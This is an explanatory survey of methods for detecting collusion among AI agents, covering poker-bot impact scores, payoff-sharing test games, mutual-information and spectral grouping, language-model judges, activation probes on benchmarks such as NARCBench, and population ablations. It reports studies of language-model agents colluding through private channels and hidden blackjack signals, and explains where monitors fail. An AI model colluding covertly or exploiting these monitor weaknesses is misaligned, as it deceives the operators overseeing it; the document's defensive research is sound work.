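A and B both lost money in this hand and C won, mostly because of the cards, so winnings alone would give no reason to suspect A and B. The total impact score adds up two players' effects on themselves and on each other. It is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12 for A and B, and −10 and −14 for the other two pairs. The marginal impact score compares each player's effect on its partner with its effect on everyone else. It is (8 + 5) + (13 + 7) = 33 for A and B, and −14 and −19 for the other pairs.

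The researchers built colluding bots so that they could test the method on known colluders. Each colluding bot learned to maximise its own winnings plus 0.9 times its partner's. The population had seven strong bots and seven weak ones, with one colluding pair in each set. The population also included accidental colluders, which always played a strategy designed to help the neighbour on one side, whoever that was. Every combination of three bots played a million hands of a simplified Texas Hold'em.

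Mazrooei (2012), in *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, ranked all 91 pairs by several scores:

| Ranked by | Strong colluders | Weak colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Money won | 1st | 11th |
| Total impact | 1st | 2nd |
| Marginal impact | 2nd | 3rd |
| Minimum impact (the smaller of the two players' contributions to the pair) | 1st | 3rd |
| Mutual impact (only the players' effects on each other) | 9th | 17th |

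Money won is a poor guide to collusion because skilled players win without colluding. Pairs of strong bots took the first ten places, and only one of those pairs was colluding. The total impact score worked much better, but the weak colluders scored 0.386 and a pair of accidental colluders scored 0.375, which is too close for any sensible cut-off to separate them.

Mutual impact failed because the strong colluders' effects on each other contributed only 0.086 to their total impact of 1.006. The rest came from each player's effect on its own expected winnings. An auditor who looked for actions that benefited the other partner would have missed most of this impact, and Kerr and Cohen's method could have the same difficulty in this kind of game.

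The value function matters as much as the score. Mazrooei first based it on a reference strategy in which every player always calls (matches the current bet). With that strategy, in a match between the two strong colluders and an honest bot, total impact ranked one colluder and the honest bot as the most suspicious pair. A more realistic reference strategy fixed this, but an auditor outside poker may not have one.

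In a second experiment with even weaker bots, none of the scores detected the weak colluding pair, because the pair lost money and its members had no gain to detect. An auditor who also wants to stop unsuccessful attempts at collusion would need another method. Mazrooei and colleagues present their method as a way to decide which pairs human investigators should examine first. It doesn't test whether a score is statistically significant, and some pair will always rank first, even in an honest population.

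### Putting agents through designed games

An auditor who runs the platform can also design situations in which coalition members behave differently from other agents. In *Learning Coalition Structures with Games*, Xu, Ling and Fang (2024) assume that each agent belongs to exactly one coalition, possibly alone, and that each coalition acts as a single player maximising its members' total payoff.

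One prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before, can then test whether agents A and B are partners. The auditor tells both agents that the default is to defect and watches whether either cooperates. If they are separate, each would drop from 1 to 0 by cooperating alone, so both defect. If they are partners, they maximize their joint payoff, which is 2 if both defect, 5 if only one defects and 6 if both cooperate. They therefore both cooperate, which reveals their partnership.

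Testing all pairs of n agents this way takes n(n − 1)/2 games. To use fewer games, the auditor can have A play a separate dilemma with each of several agents at once, with the payoffs added together. If anyone departs from the default, A has a partner among those agents. The auditor then halves the group and repeats the test until one agent remains. This takes at most n log₂ n + 3n games for the whole population. For large n, no method that gets one yes-or-no answer per game can do much better, because the answers must distinguish every way of dividing the agents into coalitions. For example, 12 agents can be divided in 4,213,597 ways, but 22 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 4,194,304, so any such method needs at least 23 games in the worst case.

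Xu, Feng and Fang (2025), in *Deviate or Not*, cut the number much further by observing which agents depart from the default. They also use a simpler game, in which one agent can give up 1 so that another gains 2. A self-interested agent won't do this, but a coalition partner will because the coalition gains 1 overall.

Suppose agents 1 and 4 are partners, and so are agents 2 and 3:

1. In the first round, each agent may pay any agent with a lower number. Agent 2 declines, so it is not agent 1's partner. Agents 3 and 4 each pay someone, but the auditor sees only that they paid.
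2. In the second round, agents 3 and 4 may pay only agent 1. Agent 4 pays, so its partner is agent 1. Agent 3 declines, so its partner must be agent 2.

The search runs for all agents at the same time and takes at most log₂ n + 2 rounds. An auditor who could also see who received each payment would need only the first round.

| Agents | One pair per game | Combined games, one answer per game (at most) | Combined games, one answer per agent (at most) |
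|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66 | 79 | 5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 964 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 12,965 | 11 |

For 12 agents, the guarantee for the first combined method is worse than simply testing every pair. It becomes better at 15 agents.

Real platforms can rarely impose arbitrary games, so both papers also cover auctions in which the auctioneer sets a minimum price for each bidder. Suppose A values an item at 10 and the next-highest value is 7. To test whether B is A's partner, the auctioneer sets B's minimum price at 7 and everyone else's at 10. If all bid honestly, A wins, pays 10 and gains nothing. But if A and B are partners, A can bid 7 and B can bid 10. B then wins, pays 7 and passes the item to A, for a joint gain of 3. For this test, the auctioneer needs good estimates of how much each bidder values the item.

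The method depends heavily on the assumption that members share payoffs. A member that values its partner's payoff at less than half its own would refuse to give up 1 unit of payoff to give the partner 2. Sellers who keep prices high only because they fear retaliation don't share payoffs, so they would refuse too. The method would therefore miss a purely tacit cartel. The opposite error is likely with language models. The agents studied by Choudhury and colleagues did favours for each other without a shared reward. If such agents gave up 1 unit to help anyone who needed it, the auditor would put the whole population into a single coalition.

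Wrong answers are another problem, because a single one sends the search into the wrong half of the list. With 12 agents and five rounds there are up to 55 answers, and at a 5% error rate nearly three of the 55 would be wrong on average. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would reduce this to about 0.4 if the errors are independent.

### Looking for dependence between agents

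If agents coordinate, knowing what one does should help to predict what another does. Mutual information measures how much it helps, in bits. If two rock-paper-scissors players choose independently, the mutual information between their moves is zero. If they have secretly agreed on a random-looking sequence in which both always make the same move, the mutual information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) calculates mutual information between agents' actions and reports that it is a good indicator of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors and in poker.

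Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, apply the same measure to hidden states, which are the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. Their spectral method returns a list of groups:

1. Record every agent's hidden states over many episodes.
2. Estimate the mutual information between each pair of agents and draw a network in which it is the strength of their link.
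3. Divide the network in two where the links are weakest.
4. Compare the average link inside the two groups with the average link between them. A ratio near 1 means that the division is not meaningful.
5. Repeat the process within each group to find smaller ones.

The method scores a division by dividing the strength of the cut links by the total link strength of the agents on each side, then adding the two results. Cutting the fewest and weakest links would often isolate one loosely connected agent. Suppose A and B have a link of 4, C and D have a link of 4, and all other links are 1. Each agent's links add up to 6. Separating A and B from C and D cuts links worth 4, for a score of 4/12 + 4/12 = 0.67. Separating A from the rest cuts links worth 6, for a score of 6/6 + 6/18 = 1.33. The first division is better because its score is lower, and its ratio of inside to outside links is 4.

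Checking every possible way to divide the agents would take too long in a large population. The method instead calculates the Fiedler vector, which has one number per agent, and divides the agents into two groups by whether their numbers are positive or negative. This is an approximation, but it gives the right answer here.

Berg and colleagues tested the method on 12 reinforcement learners in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. Agents earned more when their group chose the same action, with a bonus when the two members of a pair matched. After 20,000 episodes, the first division separated one group from the other two in four of five runs and misplaced one agent in the fifth. Further divisions recovered all six pairs in every run.

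In a longer version, two agents swapped groups at episode 10,000. Rewards dipped briefly, then returned to their earlier level, so an auditor who looked only at later rewards would have missed the change. In the hidden states, however, each agent's mutual information with its new group rose above that with its old group, and the method recovered the new groups in all five runs.

These results are less impressive than they look, because each group had its own randomly chosen target, which all its members could see, and each pair shared a second target. The hidden states of two agents that see the same target will be related even if neither influences the other. The swap has the same problem if the agents started to see their new groups' targets, as the design implies. Their links would then have changed immediately, before they had learned anything about their new partners.

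As a control, the researchers trained 12 agents separately, each to imitate one of three fixed functions. Agents with the same function agreed 98.4% of the time without ever interacting, so grouping the agents by their actions wrongly found three coalitions. The spectral method found no meaningful groups (a ratio of 1.01) when each agent received its own random inputs during measurement, but the three false groups reappeared in the hidden states when all agents received the same inputs.

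The result with separate inputs is almost inevitable, because fixed networks that receive independent inputs and exchange nothing have independent hidden states, whatever they learned earlier. Real colluders would also look unrelated in this test unless they could interact during it. A more useful experiment would keep the shared targets and compare agents whose rewards depend on each other with agents whose rewards do not. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information cannot distinguish interaction from common input, and recommend the method for screening, not as proof of collusion.

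They also applied it to a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that read descriptions of four people in two teams. In all five runs, the method recovered the teams from the hidden states at the people's names. When the text assigned Alice and Bob to one team but described Alice as working closely with Carol, the method grouped people by the team labels. The experiment tested only one model reading about teams, so it is weak evidence of whether the method would find a coalition among several language-model agents.

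Any method that examines agents in pairs can also miss coordination that needs three agents. Suppose A and B each choose high or low at random, and C chooses high only when their choices differ. Knowing one agent's choice reveals nothing about any other's, so all three pairwise links are zero, although any two choices determine the third.

### What each method mistakes for a coalition

Innocent agents are most often mistaken for coalition members when they help each other harmlessly, behave alike because they have the same model or training, or react to the same signal.

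| Method | What it assumes | Friends | Look-alikes | Agents with a shared signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit clustering | Members help each other, and records show who helped whom | Flagged | Cleared unless they also help each other | Cleared unless the signal makes them help each other |
| Collusion tables | Collusion raises a pair's joint winnings, and the value function is good | Flagged if their help raises those winnings | Usually cleared, but careless players can score like colluders | Usually cleared |
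| Designed games | Members share payoffs and answer without errors | Flagged if they value each other's payoffs | Cleared if self-interested; flagged if generous to everyone | Cleared, because the auditor controls the game |
| Mutual information between actions | Members' actions depend on each other | Flagged if they coordinate | Flagged if they see the same inputs | Flagged |
| Spectral grouping | Members' hidden states depend on each other | Flagged if they coordinate | Flagged if they see the same inputs | Flagged |

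In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one language model might cooperate because each expects the other to reason the same way. They could then be mistaken for a coalition even though they don't share payoffs. The game in which only one agent can pay avoids this problem, because the other agent makes no choice to predict.

An auditor who can observe a shared signal can correct for it. Suppose two ice-cream sellers charge a high price on hot days and a low price on cold days, and half the days are hot. Their prices have a mutual information of 1 bit across all days, but zero within hot days or within cold days, so the weather explains all of the dependence. If some dependence remained, the auditor would have a better reason to suspect collusion, though the sellers might still share another signal that the auditor can't see.

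Using two methods helps most when they make different mistakes. If spectral grouping and mutual information between actions identify the same agents, those agents may just be reacting to a shared input. If spectral grouping and a designed game identify the same agents, a shared input is a much less likely explanation, although the agents may still be friends rather than a coalition.

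## Evidence from messages and model internals

Payoffs and actions can show that agents act together without showing why, but messages sometimes reveal the reason. If two agents wrote down a plan to push a third out of the good jobs, an auditor no longer has to consider whether friendship or a shared signal explains their behavior. A model's activations, or hidden states, may contain similar information when the messages do not. Both kinds of evidence can also appear before payoffs can be measured.

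### Reading transcripts with a language model

An auditor with thousands of runs can't read every conversation, so researchers often use another language model as a judge. Its prompt contains the transcript, background on the task and scoring rules. The rules can be broad, like the 0-to-5 ratings in *Colosseum*, or narrow. *Sticky Collusion* uses a judge written by Shi, Zhang and Yang that only answers yes or no. It reads the messages that two agents exchange before each decides whether to accept the other's work, which they are supposed to check against a complete log. It answers yes if one agent promises to accept and the other promises the same in reply, or if one proposes that both accept and the other explicitly agrees. It answers no if a proposal goes unanswered or if the two agents' promises are unrelated.

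Researchers check a judge by having people label some of the same text. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) used a judge to label which of two options each message supported. Three people labelled 60 of the messages, and their majority agreed with the judge on 97%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.93. Nakamura and colleagues' judge had a harder task and matched human ratings less closely on tampering than on whether agents colluded. A third of the transcripts in that comparison came from agents instructed to collude, so some of the agreement may come from obvious cases.

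The judge's prompt matters as much as the model. Rose and colleagues tested judges on 40 blackjack sessions. In half of them, two of the four players secretly worked as a card-counting team, and their public conversation was meant to look ordinary.

| Judge | What the prompt included | Collusive sessions flagged (of 20) | Honest sessions flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | A general request to watch for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 |
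| Qwen3-32B | A description of the threat | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | The description and examples of card counting | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples of collusion in committees | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A general request to watch for anything suspicious | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A description of the threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The description and examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |
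| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of collusion in committees | 11 | 0 |

With the general prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 caught every team, but only because it flagged every session. It separated the sessions perfectly when it had examples of the same kind of collusion, but an auditor facing a new kind won't have those examples.

A transcript can also fail to show coordination that exists, so a clean report from a judge does not clear the agents.

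### From activations to a suspicion score

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Rose and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of agents' public messages, in five layers near the middle of the network. They then fitted a logistic regression to find the direction that best separates colluders from honest agents. An agent's suspicion score is its position along that direction:

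s = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where z is the list of standardised activations and d is the direction, scaled to a length of 1. If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, and the direction were (0.6, 0.8), the score would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer.

To use a probe, an auditor needs labelled examples of collusion and access to every agent's activations. A company that runs open-weight models has that access, but only the provider has it for a closed model.

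### Combining the scores into one test

The auditor now has one score per agent and wants to know whether any group is colluding. If only one group could be colluding and its effect on the scores were known, the best test would use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the scores if that group colludes divided by their probability if nobody does. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate is more likely to detect the collusion.

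When the group is unknown, Rose and colleagues use the generalised likelihood ratio. It compares the best explanation that includes a colluding group with the best explanation that includes none:

Λ(X) = [maximum over G and θ of p_G(X | θ)] ÷ [maximum over θ₀ of p₀(X | θ₀)]

Here X is the observed data, such as the agents' scores, and G is a possible group of two or more agents. The numerator uses the probability of the data if G colludes, and the denominator uses the probability if nobody does. θ and θ₀ are the other unknowns, such as the normal level of the scores and how far collusion raises them. The test reports collusion when Λ exceeds a threshold.

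Under simple assumptions the formula reduces to something an auditor could calculate by hand. Suppose that exactly two of four agents would collude, and that scores vary independently around their averages in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then only one number matters, which Rose and colleagues call the Deception Split:

S = average of the two highest scores − average of the two lowest scores, and ln Λ = S² ÷ 2σ²

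If the scores are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 and σ is 1, then S = 2 and Λ is about 7.4. The test uses these scores to pick the most suspicious pair, so this value of Λ does not mean that collusion is 7.4 times as likely as honesty. With four honest agents, S would still average about 1.3. The auditor therefore has to set the threshold from honest runs, for the same reason that a search through many possible coalitions needs a correction.

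If collusion raises only one agent's score and the auditor already knows the normal level and spread of honest scores, the same formula reduces to the highest score in the group.

The best statistic depends on how many agents collude and how much each one's score rises. Suppose 100 agents' scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when all are honest. If one agent colludes and its score rises by 5, it stands out as the highest, but the group average rises by only 0.05, half its standard error. If 50 agents collude and their scores each rise by 0.5, the average rises by 2.5 standard errors, while the highest score hardly changes. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is the most powerful in every case, and think that none is likely to exist. They also tried three heuristic methods, one of which averages the similarity between each pair of agents' activations.

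### How well the probes performed

Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts, all with groups of four agents:

- **Core** has 50 committee scenarios in 17 fields, such as medicine and hiring. In a collusion run, two agents have a private channel and instructions to push the committee toward a particular option. In a control run, all four have honest instructions.
- **Transfer** has 72 runs of six other tasks, including code review and stock analysis, half of them with colluders.
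- **Stego** consists of the 40 blackjack sessions.

The researchers trained the probes on Core alone and applied them unchanged to the other two parts. They report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen control run. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every collusion run scores higher than every control run.

| Model | Stego, best of five methods | Stego, worst | Transfer, best | Transfer, worst |
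|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

On Stego, the best method for each model scored 0.99 to 1.00, but an auditor would not have known in advance which method that was. For example, comparing the activations of each pair was the best method for GPT-OSS-20B and the worst for DeepSeek-R1.

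AUROC is also a poor measure of performance at a strict threshold. When Rose and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 1% of control runs, the best method for Llama detected only 38% of the collusion runs in Transfer. On Stego, one method detected every collusion run, but 20 control sessions are too few to establish a 1% false-alarm rate, because even if none raised a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With eight agents, two of them colluding, the best AUROC for Qwen on Transfer fell from 0.88 to 0.64.

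The probes were much worse at detecting collusion that nobody had instructed. Rose and colleagues adapted one test from Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which two agents had to accept or reject each other's work but could not send enough information to check it. At least one agent accepted anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of the five methods were no better than chance at identifying these rounds, and the best scored 0.73. The labels are questionable, since a round counted as collusive even if only one agent accepted, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may just have judged badly. In a second test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but only four agents in 1,152 runs showed the behaviour the researchers were looking for.

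Mohsin and Rahman also applied a probe to collusion from Shi, Zhang and Yang's experiments, and the probe scored exactly 0.50. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.89, because the agents discussed the arrangement openly in their channel. Rose and colleagues found open discussion in only 2 of their 229 rounds, but they looked in the agents' justifications and later reflections. An auditor should read everything the agents wrote before concluding that the text contains no evidence.

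### Words that only two agents share

A probe can detect only what its labelled examples trained it to detect. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) presents a detector that needs no examples of collusion. It uses the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into words the model is disposed to say. The J-space is the set of activations that a short weighted list of such words can describe.

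In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the lens turned up words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse for 86 of 100 colluders just before they replied. The same agents with honest instructions had such words in 33 cases. A third is far too many for an alarm based on these words alone, so the detector, J-PACT, looks for words that one pair of agents shares and the others do not:

1. Describe each agent's activations as a weighted list of words, and convert the weights into shares that add up to 1.
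2. For each pair and each word, multiply the two agents' shares and take the square root.
3. Subtract the average of the same quantity between members of the pair and agents outside it, and keep the result if it is positive.
4. Average the results over words, layers and rounds. The highest-scoring pair gives the run its score.

Suppose a word has shares of 0.16 for A, 0.09 for B, and 0.01 each for C and D. The geometric mean of A's and B's shares is √(0.16 × 0.09) = 0.12. The geometric means of each pair member's share with each outsider's share average 0.035, so the word contributes 0.12 − 0.035 = 0.085. A word that all four use equally contributes nothing.

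The table gives average AUROC over four models. The word-list method measures how strongly activations point toward 18 words such as "secretly", "signal" and "scheme".

| Method | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes trained on labelled collusion | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| J-PACT | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |
| Word list | 0.745 | 0.652 | 1.000 |

J-PACT improved as it observed more of a conversation, scoring 0.78 after one committee round and 0.92 after three. It assumes that all the agents run on the same model and that honest agents have the same role. It did no better than chance in Transfer, possibly because the agents there have different roles and J-PACT observed each of them only once.

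In 99% of the Core runs that J-PACT flagged, its highest-scoring pair was either the two colluders or the other two agents, compared with 33% for random guessing. The method can't tell which pair is colluding, because with four agents step 3 subtracts the same value from both. An investigator would still have to examine all four agents, but would know how to split them into pairs.

### What the probes may be reading

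High scores like these can have explanations other than collusion. Mohsin and Rahman tested three such explanations with 2,500 committee runs, built on the same 50 scenarios as Core, and 1,476 code-review runs.

A monitor that scores a run after the vote can find successful collusion just by reading the votes. A rule that flags any run with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and found nothing before it. Language-model judges scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Mohsin and Rahman say that Core has this problem. An appendix by Rose and colleagues describes using only the discussion before the vote, which would avoid the problem, but they still kept only the collusion runs in which both colluders voted for their target. Whether or not the monitor saw the votes, the perfect scores on Core are little evidence of how well it detects failed attempts.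 Stego has no vote, so its scores need another explanation.

**The probe detects the instruction.** In NARCBench, every colluding agent, and no honest one, is instructed to collude. A probe could score perfectly by detecting that instruction, whatever the agent decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction plus a note saying they had declined it. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' recipe could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (0.46). A re-implementation of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

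Including refusers in the training data seemed to solve the problem until the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input. They also trained a probe on agents that all had the same prompt and could choose whether to join.

| What the probe had to separate | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders from refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
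| Colluders from refusers, with the instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join from agents that chose not to | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The probe trained on free choices appears to detect something about the decision itself, but it is not yet a usable monitor. Its best version caught 45% of attempts at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest runs. The probe trained with refusers caught 86%, but largely by detecting the instruction.

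This pitfall probably explains much of the near-perfect result on Stego. The 18-word list also separated the blackjack sessions perfectly, and the colluders' prompts contain several of those words, including "secretly", "signal" and "scheme". J-PACT may have the same weakness, because two agents with the same secret instructions will share words that others lack. Nobody has yet tested J-PACT on refusers. One result from Molinari and Bettineschi suggests that model internals can reveal more than the presence of the instruction. Swapping the internal directions for "hot" and "negative" in a player receiving a hidden signal made it misread 57% of negative signals as hot, up from 2%. The model evidently used those directions to interpret the signal.

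An instruction detector can still be useful when an attacker has given an agent instructions without the operator's knowledge. Probes may also detect goals that no prompt contains. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some agents on colluders' replies until they pursued the goal without any instruction. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from agents fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. However, its usual threshold also flagged 21% of the honest runs, and it may have detected traces of the training text rather than the goal.

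**The public record may contain no evidence of collusion.** In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that used the option each member had publicly supported in each round. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught only 5% of attempts. So when a probe outperforms a transcript judge, as on Stego, the reason may be that the probe has access to more information, not that the judge missed evidence in the transcript.

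### How many alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose 1 run in 200 is collusive, and a detector catches 90% of collusive runs and flags 5% of honest ones. In 10,000 runs:

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Collusive | 50 | 45 |
| Honest | 9,950 | about 498 |

Only 45 of the 543 flagged runs, or about 8%, are collusive. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise that share to 31% if the detection rate stayed the same, or to 16% with the 38% detection rate that Rose and colleagues measured on Transfer at that threshold.

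The false-alarm rate can also rise when the setting changes. Mohsin and Rahman set thresholds to give 1% false alarms on one task and got 2.5% and 4% when they moved the probes to another. An operator can correct this by resetting the threshold on honest runs of the new task, if it is confident that those runs are honest.

A flagged run is therefore a reason to investigate with another kind of evidence, not with a second probe that had the same training.

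### Monitoring a run as it unfolds

An operator may want to stop collusion before a run ends, which means checking after every round. Repeating an ordinary test at the 5% level makes a false alarm more likely, just as testing many pairs does. After 20 independent checks of honest agents, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Checks on accumulating data are not independent, but the chance of a false alarm still grows as checks are repeated.

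Sequential tests avoid this by keeping a running score of the evidence. The score starts at 1, and after each round the auditor multiplies it by a number that averages at most 1 if nobody is colluding. The auditor raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Ville's inequality guarantees that a run without collusion has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however many times the auditor looks. Without collusion, the average score stays at or below 1 even if the auditor stops each run that reaches 20. If more than one run in 20 got that far, the average would be above 1.

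Suppose a suspicious message appears in 20% of honest rounds and 60% of collusive ones. A round with the message multiplies the total by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a round without it multiplies the total by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. In an honest run, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, as the guarantee requires.

| Round | Suspicious message? | Multiply by | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 3 | 3 |
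| 2 | Yes | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | No | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 | 13.5 |
| 5 | Yes | 3 | 40.5 (alarm) |

Rose and colleagues also give a formula for turning a p-value into a multiplier. A p-value of 0.05 becomes only about 1.8, so it would take six such rounds in a row to reach 20. The formula is conservative so that the auditor can check the results at any time. To keep the guarantee, the auditor must first use honest runs to convert each suspicion score into a p-value that is valid given the earlier rounds. The paper's summary puts the score straight into the formula, which would be a mistake because suspicious behavior produces a high score but a low p-value. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested the procedure.

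Mohsin and Rahman tested a simpler live alarm, with its threshold set so that only 1% of honest runs would trigger it at any point in the four rounds. It caught 93% of attempts, usually in the round when the instruction arrived, so it too was probably detecting the instruction. A sequential test has the same weakness if its scores come from such a probe, because it controls how often chance causes an alarm but doesn't change what the probe measures. The 5% limit also applies to each run separately, so 10,000 honest runs could produce 500 false alarms.

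### Plans that fail

Detection from messages and activations depends very little on whether the collusion works. The probe that caught 86% of all attempts in Mohsin and Rahman's committees also caught 81% of the failed ones. In NARCBench's code reviews, honest reviewers almost always spotted the flaw the colluders were trying to get approved, yet several methods detected the attempt nearly perfectly. In three of the 20 collusive blackjack sessions, the player receiving the signals tended to bet less when the odds were better. Those sessions still counted as collusion, though the team probably gained nothing from it.

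Harmless plans can also cause false alarms. The probe trained on free choices produced its worst ones on agents that had coordinated honestly in private. Messages and activations can therefore show that agents coordinated or planned to, but not that coalition members gained or that anyone else lost. To show either, an auditor has to compare payoffs with those in a population where the coalition could not operate.

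## Designing an ablation across whole populations

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what that part does. In a population ablation, the experimenter prevents a coalition from coordinating in some populations, lets it coordinate in others, and compares what members and outsiders earn in each. This requires a simulation or a copy of the system that the experimenter can run many times. A company may have one for its own agents, but a regulator rarely has one for a live market.

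### Why one run is not enough

In the six-agent example, colluding members earn 13 and outsiders earn 8. This gap of 5 overstates the members' gain of 3, because the coalition also pushes outsiders below the 10 that everyone earns without it.

Coalition members may also be more capable than outsiders. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, an agent that accepted a secret tool chose a partner to share it with. When the tool was a strategic hint, GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 97% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose GPT-4.1 99% of the time. If agents prefer capable partners, members will out-earn outsiders even when the coalition gives them no advantage.

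Randomising agents within a single population would balance ability, but the agents would still affect each other. If an experimenter picks one of two partners at random and cuts off its access to their private channel, the other partner can no longer use it either, so neither is left unaffected for comparison.

Statisticians call it interference when one individual's treatment affects another's outcome. Vaccine researchers face this problem constantly, because vaccinating some people protects their neighbours. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes a common working assumption called partial interference, which is that effects spread within a group but not between groups. Researchers can then randomise whole groups, which for learning agents means whole populations.

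The assumption of partial interference can fail too. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) gives the example of an urban renewal programme that draws capital away from other towns, making them a poor comparison. Simulated markets that share customers or a memory store have the same problem. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated shared a message board, so an experiment on them would have had one population, not 1,200.

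Agents that interact are not independent observations either. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) studied groups of eight copies of one language model. Each copy had a private briefing, and some groups then talked for 30 rounds about how to divide a budget. All agents took a short personality test before and after. Answers shifted about 0.9 points more, summed over five traits, in groups that talked than in groups that had the same briefings but did not talk.

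Agents in the same group also tended to shift by similar amounts in some conditions, with a correlation of up to 0.13. At 0.13, the design effect, the factor by which this correlation exaggerates the sample size, was 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.13 = 1.91, so 64 agents in eight groups provide about as much information as 34 independent agents. The correlation between colluding partners' payoffs could be much higher. Zheng and colleagues recommend counting each interacting population as one observation. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly averages decisions within each pair before comparing message conditions with a no-message control.

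### Effects on members, outsiders and everyone

In a two-stage vaccine trial, researchers first randomly assign each group a policy, such as vaccinating half its people or none, and then randomly choose who gets the vaccine. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras, used this design for health education. The researchers randomised the share of households to be treated in each cluster of villages, then randomised which households received the programme. This let them estimate effects on untreated neighbours as well as on treated households.

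*Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* summarises the four effects that Hudgens and Halloran (2008) defined for such trials. Each effect has a counterpart for coalitions.

| Effect | Comparison in a vaccine trial | Counterpart for a coalition | Six-agent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same group | Payoff gap | 13 − 8 = 5 |
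| Indirect | Unvaccinated people in groups with and without vaccination | Outsider loss, with the sign reversed | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Total | Vaccinated people, and people in groups without vaccination | Member gain | 13 − 10 = 3 |
| Overall | Everyone in groups with and without vaccination | Change in the average payoff | 9.67 − 10 = −0.33 |

The total effect is the direct effect plus the indirect effect, or 5 − 2 = 3. Despite its name, it covers only the treated agents, not the sum of everyone's payoffs. The change in that sum is the overall effect times the number of agents, or −0.33 × 6 ≈ −2.

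The payoff gap equals the direct effect only if membership is random. Otherwise it also includes any difference in ability between members and outsiders. Member gain and outsider loss avoid this problem if the experimenter compares the same agents in both arms, where an arm is a set of populations that get the same treatment. In a population with the coalition disabled, "members" are the agents that would have belonged to it, so the experimenter has to label them before the run in both arms.

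### Ways to disable a coalition

| Ablation | What it isolates | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Close the private channel | The effect of private messages | Members share less information about the task, and may still coordinate in public |
| Remove the shared reward | Members' stake in each other's success | Harmless teamwork disappears too |
| Erase shared memory | Plans and retaliation that depend on past rounds | Members forget what they learned about the task |
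| Replace members with matched agents | Coordination between these particular agents | Replacements may differ in ability and are strangers to the outsiders |
| Reassign membership at random | Membership, separately from ability | Some of the new coalitions would never have formed by themselves |
| Delete the members | The members' presence | Fewer agents share the work and the rewards |

A reinforcement learner uses its reward only while learning, so removing a shared reward from a trained agent has no effect until the agent trains again. For a language-model agent, the experimenter removes the instruction to maximise the joint payoff and should replace it with a neutral instruction of similar length.

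A shared reward can also support cooperation that benefits outsiders. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023), learners without teammates ended up in mutual defection. Giving each learner one teammate produced widespread cooperation, even though an agent met its teammate only 3% of the time. Removing the shared reward from that population would make everyone worse off. If some members were also running a cartel, the lost cooperation could hide the benefit of ending the cartel.

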